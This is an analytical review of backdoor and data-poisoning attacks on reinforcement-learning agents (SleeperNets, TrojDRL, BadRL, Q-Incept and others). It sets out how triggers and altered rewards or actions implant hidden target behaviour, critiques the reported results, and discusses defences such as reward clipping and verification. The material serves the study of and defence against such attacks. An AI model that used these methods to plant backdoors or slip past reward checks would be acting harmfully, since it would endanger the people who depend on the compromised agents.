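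Two theorems follow. The first, on success, is that a policy is optimal in the triggered states of the altered task if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1. The second, on stealth, is that a policy is optimal in the clean states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally, that each one corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the current policy. Real attackers don't know these values, so SleeperNets waits until an episode ends and estimates them from the rewards that followed each state, whereas TrojDRL has to set each reward immediately.

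The theorems describe optimal policies, so they don't guarantee that a learner will find one in a finite amount of training. For example, they hold at any poisoning rate above zero, but on Highway Merge, a driving task, SleeperNets had an ASR of only 1.1% with a budget of 0.1% of states. The theorems also treat each state separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for clean and triggered states, so learning about one can disturb what it has learned about the other. Rathbun and colleagues caution that larger reward changes may make it harder for the network to generalise.

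The stealth theorem also covers only what the victim can see in the return. It does not bound the size of the altered rewards. The paper names this as the attack's main limitation, because a victim could scan for outliers. Rathbun and colleagues showed a year later that clipping rewards to their normal range can make the attack fail outright.

### Six tasks, and more settings for one attack than for the others

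All the victim agents learned with PPO. Two of the tasks were the Atari games Breakout and Q\*bert, which the researchers included to check earlier results and found very easy to poison. The others were Car Racing, Highway Merge, the simulated car with distance sensors (Safety Car), and the Bitcoin trading task. Every task had a fixed list of actions; the researchers converted continuous controls into such a list where necessary. They chose target actions that could do serious damage at the wrong moment, such as turning right in Car Racing or betting everything on a fall in the Bitcoin price. The trigger on image tasks was a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard.

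The table gives the ASR, with the clean-return ratio in brackets, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 100% (100%) | 99.8% (97.7%) | 99.3% (84.4%) |
| Q\*bert | 100% (100%) | 98.4% (100%) | 47.2% (100%) |
| Car Racing | 100% (97.0%) | 73.0% (26.6%) | 44.1% (98.1%) |
| Highway Merge | 100% (99.0%) | 57.2% (91.4%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| Safety Car | 100% (96.5%) | 86.7% (81.3%) | 70.6% (83.6%) |
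| Bitcoin trading | 100% (100%) | 97.5% (100%) | 38.8% (100%) |

The table compares SleeperNets with restricted versions of two published attacks. TrojDRL-W is the weak version of TrojDRL, in which the attacker cannot change the agent's actions. BadRL-M uses a hand-made trigger, whereas the original BadRL computes one to suit the victim's network. These restrictions are sensible because Rathbun and colleagues wanted to compare ways of altering rewards under similar access. But the table doesn't show that SleeperNets beats the unrestricted version of either attack.

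The researchers ran each attack with a smaller and a larger value of $c$ and reported the better result. They chose the two values and the poisoning budget based on the rival attacks, which had little success with a smaller $c$ and began to lower clean returns with a larger one. For SleeperNets, they also tried three values of $\alpha$, which controls how much of the future value the attack subtracts. The reported SleeperNets result was therefore chosen from six combinations of settings on most tasks, compared with two for each rival.

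On Safety Car, SleeperNets' lead in clean return may be mostly due to its having six versions tested, against two settings for each rival. Its clean-return ratios ranged from 73.6% to 96.5%, with an average of about 84%. TrojDRL-W's two settings gave 78.2% and 81.3%, and BadRL-M's gave 78.8% and 83.6%. The 96.5% in the table is the best of six noisy results. SleeperNets' lead in ASR on this task is much more secure, since all six versions reached 100%.

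On Car Racing, by contrast, four of the six versions had an ASR below 75%. With $\alpha = 0$ it was 22% or 23%, which may be little more than how often an ordinary driver turns right. Subtracting the full future value raised it to between 97% and 100%, which is the best evidence in the paper for the mechanism behind the success theorem. On the other five tasks, SleeperNets also reached 100% with $\alpha = 0$ for at least one value of $c$. That version gives a fixed reward in triggered states, as TrojDRL does, and differs from TrojDRL only in the correction on the preceding step and the later timing. Those two features, rather than the subtraction, must explain most of its lead on those tasks.

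The selection also affects the results reported for competing attacks. For TrojDRL-W in Car Racing, the table shows the larger $c$, which failed on stealth with a clean return of 26.6%. With the smaller $c$, the attack kept 96.2% of the return but its ASR was 18.1%, so neither setting is a good attack.

### Triggers added to an episode of good play

The ASR figures come from running clean episodes and then adding the trigger to each state. This is the right test for an attacker who shows the trigger briefly, because the agent always reaches the first triggered frame by playing normally. It also compares attacks on similar sets of states, whereas an agent that crashes early in a live test contributes few states.

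The method is less informative about a trigger that stays on. In Breakout the target action was "move right". After the agent had obeyed for about a second, the paddle would be against the right-hand wall, often with the ball somewhere else, and a competent player is seldom in that position. A success rate of 100% on states from clean episodes makes it likely that the agent would keep choosing "move right", but the experiment didn't test this. The theorem covers every triggered state, so here too the measurement is narrower than the claim it supports.

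The definition of success in *SleeperNets* is not unusual. Rathbun and colleagues still used it in 2026 for tasks with a fixed list of actions. *Angel or Demon* (2026), which studies how methods for keeping a network adaptable affect backdoors, instead divides the number of successes by the number of times the trigger occurs. If those occurrences come from live play, they include states that follow earlier misbehaviour. The paper also reports the agent's score with the backdoor active and inactive, and the score of a random policy.

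The SleeperNets results don't include the agent's score when the trigger is present, so they don't measure the damage. The researchers believe most attacks succeeded on the Bitcoin task because an agent that makes a bad bet can correct it the next day and risks only one day's price change. If that is right, the 100% success rate on that task partly reflects how little the agent loses by taking the target action.

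The paper does not report how often an unpoisoned agent takes the target action in triggered states, but for Highway Merge, the results for a rival attack, BadRL-M, provide an estimate. The BadRL-M agents kept 100% of the clean return and took the target action, merging right, in 0.2% of states with the checkerboard trigger. An unpoisoned agent would very probably do the same, so almost all of SleeperNets' 100% success rate on this task must come from the backdoor.

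### Clean returns with a ceiling

Capping clean-return ratios at 100% makes the results look more consistent than they are. On Breakout the ratio is 100% with a standard deviation of 24.1 points, and on Safety Car it is 96.5% with a standard deviation of 25.4. If these standard deviations are over three seeds, the standard error is about 14 points, and a real 10% loss in return could easily go unnoticed. The appendix gives standard deviations of 7 to 11 points for SleeperNets on Breakout but doesn't explain why the one in the main table is more than twice as large.

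The reported clean-return ratio sometimes differs even for the same runs. Four tables list TrojDRL-W on Highway Merge with an ASR of 57.2% and a standard deviation of 29.0, so they almost certainly describe the same three agents. Yet the clean-return ratio is 91.4% in two of the tables, 90.4% in another and 88.7% in the fourth. Differences of two or three points between attacks therefore mean little, and SleeperNets' results are best read as showing no large loss of return.

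### Why 0.001% is not a budget

Each task had a poisoning budget, the largest share of states the attacker could alter. It was 0.03% for the Atari games, 0.005% for Bitcoin trading and 0.5% for the other three tasks. The much lower rates that the paper highlights, 0.001% on Breakout and 0.0006% on Bitcoin trading, result from a rule that paused poisoning whenever the current ASR was 100% and resumed it if the ASR fell. The researchers applied this rule to all three attacks, but SleeperNets benefited most because it often reached 100% early.

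An invented run shows what the rate then measures. Suppose the victim trains for 10 million steps, the budget is 0.03%, and the backdoor is complete after 333,000 steps. By then the attacker has altered 100 states. If the ASR never slips, the rate over the whole run is

$$\beta = \frac{100}{10{,}000{,}000} = 0.001\%$$

If the victim had trained for 20 million steps, the same 100 poisoned states would have given a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. The attack would not have been usefully stealthier, because more clean training at the end does not hide the poisoned states at the beginning. An attacker who set the budget to 0.001% in advance would have to spread those 100 states over the entire run, one in every 100,000, and could well fail. Rathbun and colleagues say that budgets below the ones they chose would have significantly reduced the success of all three attacks.

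The gap between budget and final rate gives some evidence about whether the backdoor persists. On Breakout the final rate was a thirtieth of the budget. If the attack used its full budget while active, it was active for about 3% of training, and the ASR stayed at 100% for nearly all the rest. The same calculation for Bitcoin trading gives 12% of training. This suggests that the backdoor doesn't fade quickly under ordinary training, but the evidence is weak because the attacker could resume poisoning at any time.

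Stopping at the right moment also requires access that the poisoning rate doesn't reflect. SleeperNets inserts the trigger into stored data after the episode, so the agent never acts on a triggered state during training, and the training log doesn't show the ASR. To know when to stop, the attacker has to run the victim's current network on triggered states. The paper's comparison of attacks lists only states and rewards as the access SleeperNets needs. An attacker who controls the training server could presumably query the network too, and the paper assumes direct control of the training process, defending this assumption by citing 5,175 server breaches in Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches. In 2026, Rathbun and colleagues presented an attack that leaves rewards alone, and described the need to read and write rewards as a much stronger and less realistic form of access.

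$\beta$ also leaves out some of the altered data. It counts the states that carry the trigger, but SleeperNets changes the reward on the step before each of them as well, so the number of altered steps can be twice what $\beta$ implies. For TrojDRL-W, the two numbers are the same. Even doubled, 0.001% is a tiny share. A more serious problem is that $\beta$ doesn't measure the size of the changes, because a single reward of 40 in a log of values below 1 is far easier to notice than a hundred rewards of 0.5.

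### Highway Merge across budgets and reward sizes

Farama's documentation for the simulator describes Highway Merge as a task in which a car should drive fast and avoid collisions while making room for traffic joining from a ramp. The target action, merging right, can cause a crash, and the researchers suspect this is why the rival attacks did worst on this task. They varied the budget with $c$ fixed at 40 and $\alpha$ at 0. The table again gives ASR, with the clean-return ratio in brackets.

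| Poisoning budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% (99.9%) | 4.7% (98.9%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 0.25% | 95.1% (98.8%) | 5.0% (97.1%) | 0.3% (100%) |
| 0.5% | 100% (99.1%) | 57.2% (88.7%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 1% | 100% (96.5%) | 73.0% (82.4%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 2.5% | 100% (98.0%) | 92.1% (89.1%) | 10.9% (99.4%) |
| 5% | 99.9% (77.4%) | 83.9% (64.8%) | 37.4% (93.7%) |

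The paper's appendix swaps the rows of the two competing attacks. This must be a mistake, since the main text reports the ASR above 90% for TrojDRL-W, and the 57.2% at a budget of 0.5% matches its results elsewhere.

SleeperNets' ASR rises sharply from 1.1% at a budget of 0.1% to 95.1% at 0.25%, so testing only the lowest budget would have suggested that the attack doesn't work. From 0.25% to 2.5%, its ASR is high and its clean return is nearly full. At 5% the return drops to 77.4%, but the standard deviation is 36 points, so one bad run may have caused the drop. TrojDRL-W needs ten times SleeperNets' budget to reach an ASR above 90%, and loses 11% of the return. No setting gives TrojDRL-W both a high ASR and an intact return, which is the clearest advantage for SleeperNets in the paper.

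BadRL-M failed because it inserts the trigger only into states where the target action would do the most harm, and this road has few such states. It therefore used much less than its budget, so the attacks altered different amounts of data even though their budgets were equal.

With the budget held at 0.5%, Rathbun and colleagues also varied the size of the reward:

| Reward size $c$ | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
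|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.6% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 11.4% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 30.6% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 100% | 56.7% | 0.1% |

SleeperNets did better with a reward of 10 than TrojDRL-W with 50, and kept about 98% or more of the clean return throughout. In further runs at $c = 5$, its ASR was between 28% and 34% for all three values of $\alpha$, so even this attack needs a large enough reward here.

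By the standards of the task, a reward of 10 is already enormous. In Farama's current default settings, which may differ from those of 2024, a collision costs 1 point and driving at full speed earns 0.2. The poisoned reward of 40 is thus forty times the penalty for a crash. Spread over all training steps at a budget of 0.5%, it comes to

$$0.005 \times 40 = 0.2$$

points per step, as much as the whole bonus for driving fast. For SleeperNets the total is nearly double, because with $\alpha = 0$ the correction on the preceding step is almost as large as the poisoned reward itself, with the opposite sign. The paper treats the size of the reward changes as equal across the three attacks in these tests, which is true of the triggered steps only.

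## Q-Incept 2025 and the effect of limits on rewards

A victim who read the training log of a SleeperNets run would find rewards that the environment never gives. At ICML 2025, Rathbun and colleagues raised this objection to earlier backdoor attacks, including their own, and tested what happens when attackers must keep every reward within the normal range. SleeperNets and TrojDRL then failed on most of the seven tasks, while a new attack, Q-Incept, still reached a 100% success rate on five. Q-Incept changes the agent's recorded actions as well as its states and rewards, and it needs a second neural network to choose which steps to change.

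### Rewards the game never pays

In the Q\*bert runs, ordinary rewards were between 0 and 1, while the poisoned rewards of SleeperNets and TrojDRL ranged from −5 to +6. The range check described earlier would flag such values, and clipping rewards to between 0 and 1 would turn the −5 into 0 and the +6 into 1.

The objection applies less to TrojDRL's original rewards of 1 and −1. In their 2019 preprint, Kiourti and colleagues required the attacker to stay within the normal range of rewards, and larger values appeared only in later comparisons. For the SleeperNets paper, Rathbun and colleagues ran TrojDRL with rewards of up to 5 on Atari and 40 on Highway Merge. However, even −1 would fail a strict check in Q\*bert, because no ordinary step there gives a reward below 0.

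Reward size therefore belongs among the measures of stealth, next to clean return and the poisoning rate. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, add up the size of all reward changes,

$$C = \sum_t |r'_t - r_t|$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward and $r'_t$ is the one the learner sees, and they count changed actions separately. If all rewards must stay between 0 and 1, no single change can exceed 1. The results tables for SleeperNets and Q-Incept give the poisoning rate but no total of this kind.

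A range check protects some tasks much better than others. In a robot task from Rathbun and colleagues' 2026 paper, the agent gains 200 for crossing an intersection and loses 100 for a collision, while most steps give far smaller rewards. An attacker could set the reward on any step of that task to 200 and still pass the check.

### When the largest allowed reward is too small

An invented task shows why a limit can defeat the attack altogether. The agent starts in a state with two actions. The target action $a^+$ ends the episode and pays nothing. The alternative, $a$, leads to a state called Prosper, which pays 1 on every later step. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, so the most an attacker can do in the triggered starting state is pay 1 for $a^+$ and 0 for $a$. The two actions are then worth

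$$Q(a^+) = 1 \qquad\qquad Q(a) = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the target action $a^+$ has a return of 1 and $a$ has a return of 99, so an agent that learns well will ignore the trigger. The target action has the lower return for any $\gamma$ above 1/2. Without the limit, an attacker who sets the reward to $c$ for $a^+$ and $-c$ for $a$ would need $c$ above 49.5 to make $a^+$ the better action. Under the SleeperNets formula, the reward for $a$ would be −99.

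The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let $L$ and $U$ be the lowest and highest allowed rewards, and $s'_a$ the state that follows action $a$. With the largest allowed reward for the target action and the smallest for all others, the target action is best only if, for every other action $a$,

$$\gamma\,\big[V(s'_a) - V(s'_{a^+})\big] < U - L$$

The future reward the agent loses by taking the target action must be less than the width of the reward range. This condition is easy to meet when a wrong move loses little future reward, and impossible to meet when it ends a long episode that would have earned a high reward.

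A strong TrojDRL attacker can force the agent to try the target action more often during training, but this only makes the agent experience the early end of the episode more often and doesn't change either side of the inequality. Rangi and colleagues had already proved a related result for attacks that impose a whole policy on the agent rather than a backdoor. When rewards are bounded, an attacker who changes only the rewards or only the actions cannot always succeed, but one who changes both can. When rewards are unbounded, changing the rewards is enough.

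*TooBadRL* (2025) describes another attack that rewards the target action. It suggests setting the poisoned reward to the highest reward from an early phase of training, to match the environment's usual scale. This makes the poisoned reward harder to notice, but the inequality above implies that it will be too small on some tasks.

### Good outcomes credited to the wrong action

Q-Incept gets around the limit by changing what the target action appears to lead to. As in SleeperNets, the attacker edits the record of play before the learner trains on it. Where the agent's action seems to have been a good one, the attacker inserts the trigger into the recorded state and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent in fact did something sensible in a clean state, but the learner sees the target action followed by a good result. In the two-action task, the agent chose $a$ and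 reached Prosper, and the altered record credits this to $a^+$:

$$Q(a^+) = 1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 100 \qquad\qquad Q(a) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 99$$

The target action now has the highest value for every $\gamma$, though at $\gamma = 0.99$ only by 1 point in 100. The attacker also uses the agent's bad moves by adding the trigger, leaving the action unchanged and setting the reward to the lowest allowed value, so that actions other than the target look worse in triggered states.

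Rathbun and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantees for this approach as for SleeperNets, but with bounded rewards. The proofs assume that the attacker knows the exact value of every action, which the tested attack does not. In the formal version, the attacker also subtracts the bonus for the target action from the reward on the preceding step, so that earlier reward limits the bonus. Most steps in an Atari game give a reward of 0, which leaves nothing to subtract from, so the bonus would usually be 0 too. The tested version instead gives the highest reward regardless and cuts off the deduction at the limit. This change raised attack success and kept returns similar, but the theorem on stealth no longer strictly applies.

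An experiment on CAGE-2, a task in which the agent defends a simulated computer network, isolates the effect of changing the recorded actions. With 1% of steps poisoned, Q-Incept had an ASR of 93.2%, while a version that did not change the actions stayed below 5%.

### Seven tasks under the same limit

All the victims learned with PPO. The tasks were CAGE-2, four Atari games, Highway Merge and Safety Car. Each attack could only write rewards between the lowest and highest it had observed so far, and the researchers gave TrojDRL and SleeperNets settings large enough to use that whole range. They trained five agents per setting and averaged over 100 episodes. Each cell gives the ASR at the lower poisoning rate, then at the higher one.

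| Task | Poisoning rates | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.1%, 0.3% | 100%, 100% | 20.0%, 55.6% | 15.4%, 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.1%, 0.3% | 89.5%, 100% | 45.9%, 0% | 44.0%, 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.1%, 0.3% | 60.1%, 100% | 42.7%, 11.3% | 48.9%, 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.05%, 0.1% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99.1%, 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.05%, 0.1% | 100%, 100% | 84.0%, 87.0% | 53.4%, 54.0% |
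| CAGE-2 | 0.5%, 1% | 30.6%, 93.2% | 0%, 0.1% | 0%, 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 7.5%, 10% | 53.0%, 61.6% | 1.5%, 1.5% | 3.3%, 1.2% |

For their 2026 paper, Rathbun and colleagues ran SleeperNets without reward limits on the same four Atari games, with the same target actions and a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Its ASR was 100% on all four. With rewards limited, its ASR at the same poisoning rate was 55.6% on Q\*bert, 11.3% on Pacman and 0% on Frogger. These comparisons are the most direct evidence of how much SleeperNets depends on oversized rewards.

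However, part of the loss may come from the settings. The limited runs of SleeperNets subtracted the full future value from the poisoned reward, with $c$ set to 1. Wherever the future is worth more than about 1 point, the formula yields a negative reward even for the target action. If the limit raises this to 0, all actions earn the same reward and the agent has no incentive to prefer the target. TrojDRL doesn't have this problem, because its rewards for the target action and for the others always end up at opposite ends of the range. TrojDRL also did badly on the same tasks, so the limit itself must cause much of the loss.

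The exact limits on rewards also matter. In the SleeperNets paper's tests, a weak TrojDRL attacker who wrote rewards of 1 and −1 reached 88.2% on Q\*bert, compared with 22.5% here. The experiments differ in other ways, but a penalty of −1 doubles the gap between the target action and the rest, and a lower limit of 0 rules out that penalty.

Some of the low figures may not reflect any backdoor. Q\*bert has six actions, so an agent choosing at random would take the target action 17% of the time, and TrojDRL's 15.4% is slightly below that.

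Q-Incept's clean returns were close to those of unpoisoned agents on most tasks. On Highway Merge at 10% poisoning, the average return fell from 15.17 to 14.85, but unpoisoned agents vary by only about 0.01 on that task, so a victim who trained a comparison agent could notice the drop. On Pacman at the lower poisoning rate, the average return fell by 27%, from 629 to 457, but scores in that game vary too much to tell from five runs whether the attack caused the drop.

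### More poison can lower the success rate

Tripling the poisoning rate on Frogger lowered SleeperNets from 45.9% to 0% and TrojDRL from 44.0% to 4.4%. These drops are too large to be chance, given standard deviations of about 10 points or less. Both attacks also did worse on Pacman at the higher rate, although SleeperNets' drop is less certain because its results at the lower rate had a standard deviation of 41 points. On Q\*bert, both attacks did better at the higher rate.

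Rathbun and colleagues note these falls but don't explain them. One possibility follows from the inequality above. If the limited reward is too small to make the target action worthwhile, the network may still form a rough and overly high estimate of the action's value from a few poisoned steps. With three times as many poisoned steps, the agent can learn more accurately that the action isn't worthwhile.

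The problem also affects the 2026 attack, which doesn't change rewards. In one setting on the MuJoCo task Hopper, its success rate fell from 89.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 55.0% at 2%. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that the poisoning rate only has to be high enough for the attack to work, and that raising it further makes training less stable.

Q-Incept's results follow this pattern of a threshold and then a plateau. On Q\*bert, its ASR was 21.1% with 0.01% of steps poisoned, little better than random choice, but 98.3% at 0.03% and 100% from 0.05% up. On CAGE-2, its ASR rose from about 30% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 100% at 1.5%, then fell to 98.6% at 2%. Neither older attack exceeded 6% on CAGE-2 at any of the four rates.

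A comparison at a single poisoning rate can therefore mislead. On Frogger, Q-Incept leads SleeperNets by 44 points at 0.1% and by 100 points at 0.3%. On Pacman at 0.1%, the averages of all three attacks are within 18 points, and the standard deviations are 30 to 46 points, so the results don't establish a ranking. Testing several rates and comparing each attack at its best would be fairer.

### Easy and hard environments

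The attacks perform almost equally on Breakout, where all six success rates lie between 99.1% and 100%, even with limited rewards and as little as 0.05% of steps poisoned. The target action was the nearly harmless "do nothing", so a reward of 1 easily outweighs what the agent loses by choosing it. A high success rate on Breakout is therefore weak evidence that an attack works elsewhere. TrojDRL, for example, reached only 4.4% on Frogger.

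Rathbun and colleagues offer mostly conjectural explanations for the results on the other tasks. The car in Safety Car accelerates weakly, so an unwanted "accelerate" may do little harm. In Frogger, where the player steers a frog through traffic, moving down at the wrong moment can end the attempt immediately. They are less sure about CAGE-2, but suspect the causes are its large number of actions and the fact that doing nothing is always a poor choice.

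The Q-Incept paper gives three possible reasons for the Highway Merge results. All rewards in the task are positive, so a limited attacker cannot punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Crashes end the episode, so merging right can lose the agent much of its reward. Agents also learn the task very quickly, which leaves the attacker's second network little time to learn which actions are good.

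They tested the last of these by giving the attacker a network already trained on the clean task. Success on Highway Merge rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. The reward range and the penalty for a crash were the same in both cases, so most of Q-Incept's shortfall on this task probably comes from its network's poor early estimates. That doesn't explain why SleeperNets and TrojDRL fail there, since they don't use such a network. SleeperNets had reached 100% on Highway Merge with unlimited rewards and a twentieth of the poisoning rate.

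Poisoning rates are also a poor guide to difficulty because training length varies greatly between tasks. Highway Merge agents trained for 100,000 steps, so a 10% rate means about 10,000 poisoned steps. Breakout agents trained for 15 million steps, so a 0.05% rate means 7,500. The number of poisoned steps is therefore similar even though the rates differ by a factor of 200.

### What the attacker gives up to stay within the range

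Q-Incept needs more access than SleeperNets because the attacker must be able to rewrite recorded actions. On the Atari games, it changed the action in roughly half of the poisoned steps, or about 0.15% of all training steps at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. On CAGE-2, the share of poisoned steps with changed actions rose to about 87% by the end of training. A range check cannot detect these changes, but a victim who keeps a separate log of the actions sent to the environment could find them by comparing that log with the learner's record.

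A defender may still detect false rewards that stay inside the range. In the 2026 paper, Rathbun and colleagues point out that rewards are single numbers and usually follow fixed rules, so a defender can verify them. Recomputing the reward for a sample of steps would expose a 1 that the agent never earned, although at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the sample would need about 1,000 steps for a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned step.

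The second network slows training. On Q\*bert, training ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets and 987 under TrojDRL. At those speeds, the 15 million steps take about 5.7 hours under Q-Incept and 4.0 under SleeperNets. Rathbun and colleagues accept that a victim might notice the slowdown, but expect that training the two networks in parallel would reduce it. Q\*bert is also a favourable case, because the attacker updated the second network only once every 50 steps there, compared with every 2 steps on Highway Merge. The paper gives no training speed for Highway Merge.

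## Chosen actions and lost score in BadRL and a 2025 six-game comparison

Taking the target action can make an agent lose the game, depending on when the trigger appears and how harmful the action is at that moment. Standing still in Breakout is often harmless, but an agent that does so just before the ball reaches the paddle can lose a life. Cui and colleagues designed their BadRL attack around this difference. Vyas and colleagues later reported both success rates and lost score for four attacks on six Atari games, and the two measures often don't match.

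### How BadRL chooses its moments

BadRL scores each state by how much return the agent would lose by taking the target action there. With $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $Q^*$ for its action values, the attack value of a state is

$$V_A(s) = Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s, a^+)$$

In the Breakout example, the target action is "stay still" and the attacker considers only states in which the best move is "right". If the paddle could still reach the ball after one wasted step, the attack value is close to zero. The attacker inserts the trigger only when the current state's attack value ranks near the top of those seen so far, and uses the same rule to decide when to show the trigger to the trained agent.

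This selection requires a good estimate of $Q^*$, so Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker can run a simulator of the clean game beforehand for as long as necessary. After deployment, the attacker must also follow the game live and judge each state in time to insert the trigger. Cui and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know which learning algorithm the victim uses. But BadRL also tunes the trigger's appearance using gradients of the policy network, so the attacker needs that network or a good substitute. The poisoning rate doesn't measure any of this access, which in the main version also includes the ability to override the agent's actions during training.

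### A trigger in one state out of 200

Cui and colleagues tested BadRL on Pong, Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. They poisoned 0.003% of training steps in the first two games and 0.002% in the other two, roughly a tenth of TrojDRL's original rate. They don't name the learning algorithm, but they adopted TrojDRL's attack settings, which suggests they used the same type of actor-critic as TrojDRL.

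Cui and colleagues also report what they call sparsity, the share of states that carry the trigger during testing. The table gives the ASR, then the score drop, with sparsity in brackets. BadRL-CE is a variant that tunes the trigger by a different rule. The results are averages over 150 episodes, 30 for each of five seeds.

| Game | BadRL | BadRL-CE | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100%, 100% (4.7%) | 100%, 59.3% (2.6%) | 99.4%, 87.8% (12.5%) |
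| Breakout | 100%, 84.9% (0.5%) | 0.4%, 20.1% (1.0%) | 26.8%, 3.1% (1.0%) |
| Q\*bert | 100%, 75.9% (1.0%) | 100%, 58.1% (0.7%) | 35.3%, 5.4% (2.0%) |
| Space Invaders | 100%, 76.1% (4.9%) | 89.7%, 49.7% (3.0%) | 15.9%, 32.6% (8.6%) |

The BadRL agents kept between 93.9% and 100% of their clean return. In Breakout they lost 85% of their score even though fewer than one state in 200 carried the trigger. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 states would contain about five triggers. Breakout gives the player five lives, so one well-timed mistake per life could account for most of the loss.

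Attacks with the same ASR can do quite different damage. BadRL-CE and BadRL both reached 100% on Q\*bert, but BadRL-CE lowered the score by 58% and BadRL by 76%. In Breakout, BadRL-CE's agents almost never took the target action, yet their score fell by 20%. With a standard deviation of 16 points, that fall may be noise, or the trigger may have disturbed the agents without making them take the target action.

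BadRL used about half as many triggers as TrojDRL because of how the test was set up, though Cui and colleagues present this as a result. They let TrojDRL attack consecutive states until it had used twice as many triggers as BadRL or the game ended. They also cut TrojDRL's poisoning rate to match BadRL's. The 3% score drop that TrojDRL caused in Breakout was therefore measured under conditions chosen for BadRL, which makes the comparison less informative.

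The ASR figures also come from different kinds of states. BadRL's triggers appear only where some other action is clearly better, so a competent unpoisoned agent would rarely take the target action there. BadRL's base rate would therefore be near zero, though Cui and colleagues don't measure it. TrojDRL's consecutive states include many where the target action may be an ordinary choice.

The training curve that Cui and colleagues report for Breakout reaches an ASR of 100% after 30,000 training steps. At a poisoning rate of 0.003%, only about one of 30,000 time steps would be poisoned, so each training step must cover more than one time step. Perhaps it is a network update. If each update used 160 states, as in the learner settings behind TrojDRL, the attacker would have poisoned about 144 of 4.8 million states by then.

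### A 100% score drop in an agent that cannot play

Cui and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on Breakout, and tested two variants of BadRL, one with a hand-made trigger (BadRL-M) and one without control over actions (BadRL-W). Each cell gives the ASR, then the score drop, with the clean-return ratio in brackets.

| Poisoning rate | BadRL | BadRL-M | BadRL-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 100%, 84.9% (100%) | 4.0%, 1.2% (98.0%) | 87.6%, 78.8% (99.3%) |
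| 0.03% | 100%, 82.9% (96.8%) | 93.3%, 63.5% (83.8%) | 81.6%, 81.4% (95.7%) |
| 0.3% | 100%, 93.7% (23.6%) | 100%, 100% (0.2%) | 100%, 90.3% (52.5%) |

At the lowest rate, BadRL-M had an ASR of 4%, although it also picked states with a high attack value. The tuned trigger therefore matters a great deal at such a low rate, because choosing the right states is not enough.

At a 0.3% poisoning rate, BadRL-M looks perfect on both measures of success, but its agent earns only 0.2% of a normal score even without the trigger, so the trigger can hardly lower it further. BadRL's clean return falls to 23.6% at this rate, while TrojDRL's untargeted attacks reportedly poisoned up to 0.4% of states in some games without such a loss. BadRL may lose more because it puts false rewards exactly where the right action matters most for learning the game.

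Cui and colleagues also define the attack effectiveness rate (AER) differently from Vyas and colleagues, as a drop relative to a normally trained agent's score. If $d$ is the drop relative to a normal agent's clean score and $c$ is the clean-return ratio, the drop relative to the agent's own clean score is

$$d_{\text{own}} = 1 - \frac{1-d}{c}$$

For BadRL at 0.3%, this turns 93.7% into about 74%. For TrojDRL on Q\*bert in the four-game comparison, the same conversion implies that the trigger raised the agent's score by about 21%, because the agent kept 78.0% of the normal score without the trigger and lost only 5.4% of the normal score with it. It seems more likely that Cui and colleagues also divided by the agent's own clean score, contrary to the published definition.

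### Four attacks on six games

Vyas and colleagues compared TrojDRL and BadRL with two attacks of their own, using 150 test episodes. TrojanentRL works through a corrupted piece of training software, and InfrectroRL edits the weights of a trained network. The table gives the ASR, then the score drop, with the clean-return ratio in brackets.

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
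| Pong | 98.9%, 87.8% (98.7%) | 100%, 100% (99.7%) | 97.2%, 100% (100%) | 99.3%, 100% (100%) |
| Breakout | 26.9%, 53.1% (94.9%) | 89.9%, 95.4% (95.4%) | 29.9%, 40.8% (97.8%) | 99.9%, 98.7% (100%) |
| Q\*bert | 32.9%, 75.4% (78.0%) | 49.8%, 74.4% (75.6%) | 31.3%, 70.9% (89.5%) | 100%, 100% (85.2%) |
| Space Invaders | 26.8%, 72.6% (95.5%) | 99.8%, 95.7% (78.7%) | 23.5%, 77.9% (98.0%) | 100%, 73.4% (100%) |
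| Seaquest | 99.5%, 97.8% (76.2%) | 100%, 95.2% (92.3%) | 96.7%, 98.7% (75.8%) | 100%, 97.6% (87.3%) |
| Beam Rider | 100%, 93.5% (90.0%) | 100%, 80.4% (95.2%) | 100%, 92.2% (91.3%) | 100%, 75.6% (94.4%) |

TrojDRL lowered the Space Invaders score by 72.6% with an ASR of only 26.8%, while InfrectroRL lowered the Beam Rider score by a similar 75.6% with an ASR of 100%.

The TrojDRL column needs some caution, however. In the four games that both papers cover, its clean-return ratios match those of Cui and colleagues to the hundredth of a percentage point, as does its score drop on Pong. The other three score drops are exactly 50, 70 and 40 percentage points higher than in the earlier paper: 53.13% instead of 3.13% on Breakout, 75.35% instead of 5.35% on Q\*bert, and 72.63% instead of 32.63% on Space Invaders. Separate runs would almost never produce this pattern, so some of the figures probably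 come from the earlier paper. In that case, one of the two values for each of these three score drops is wrong.

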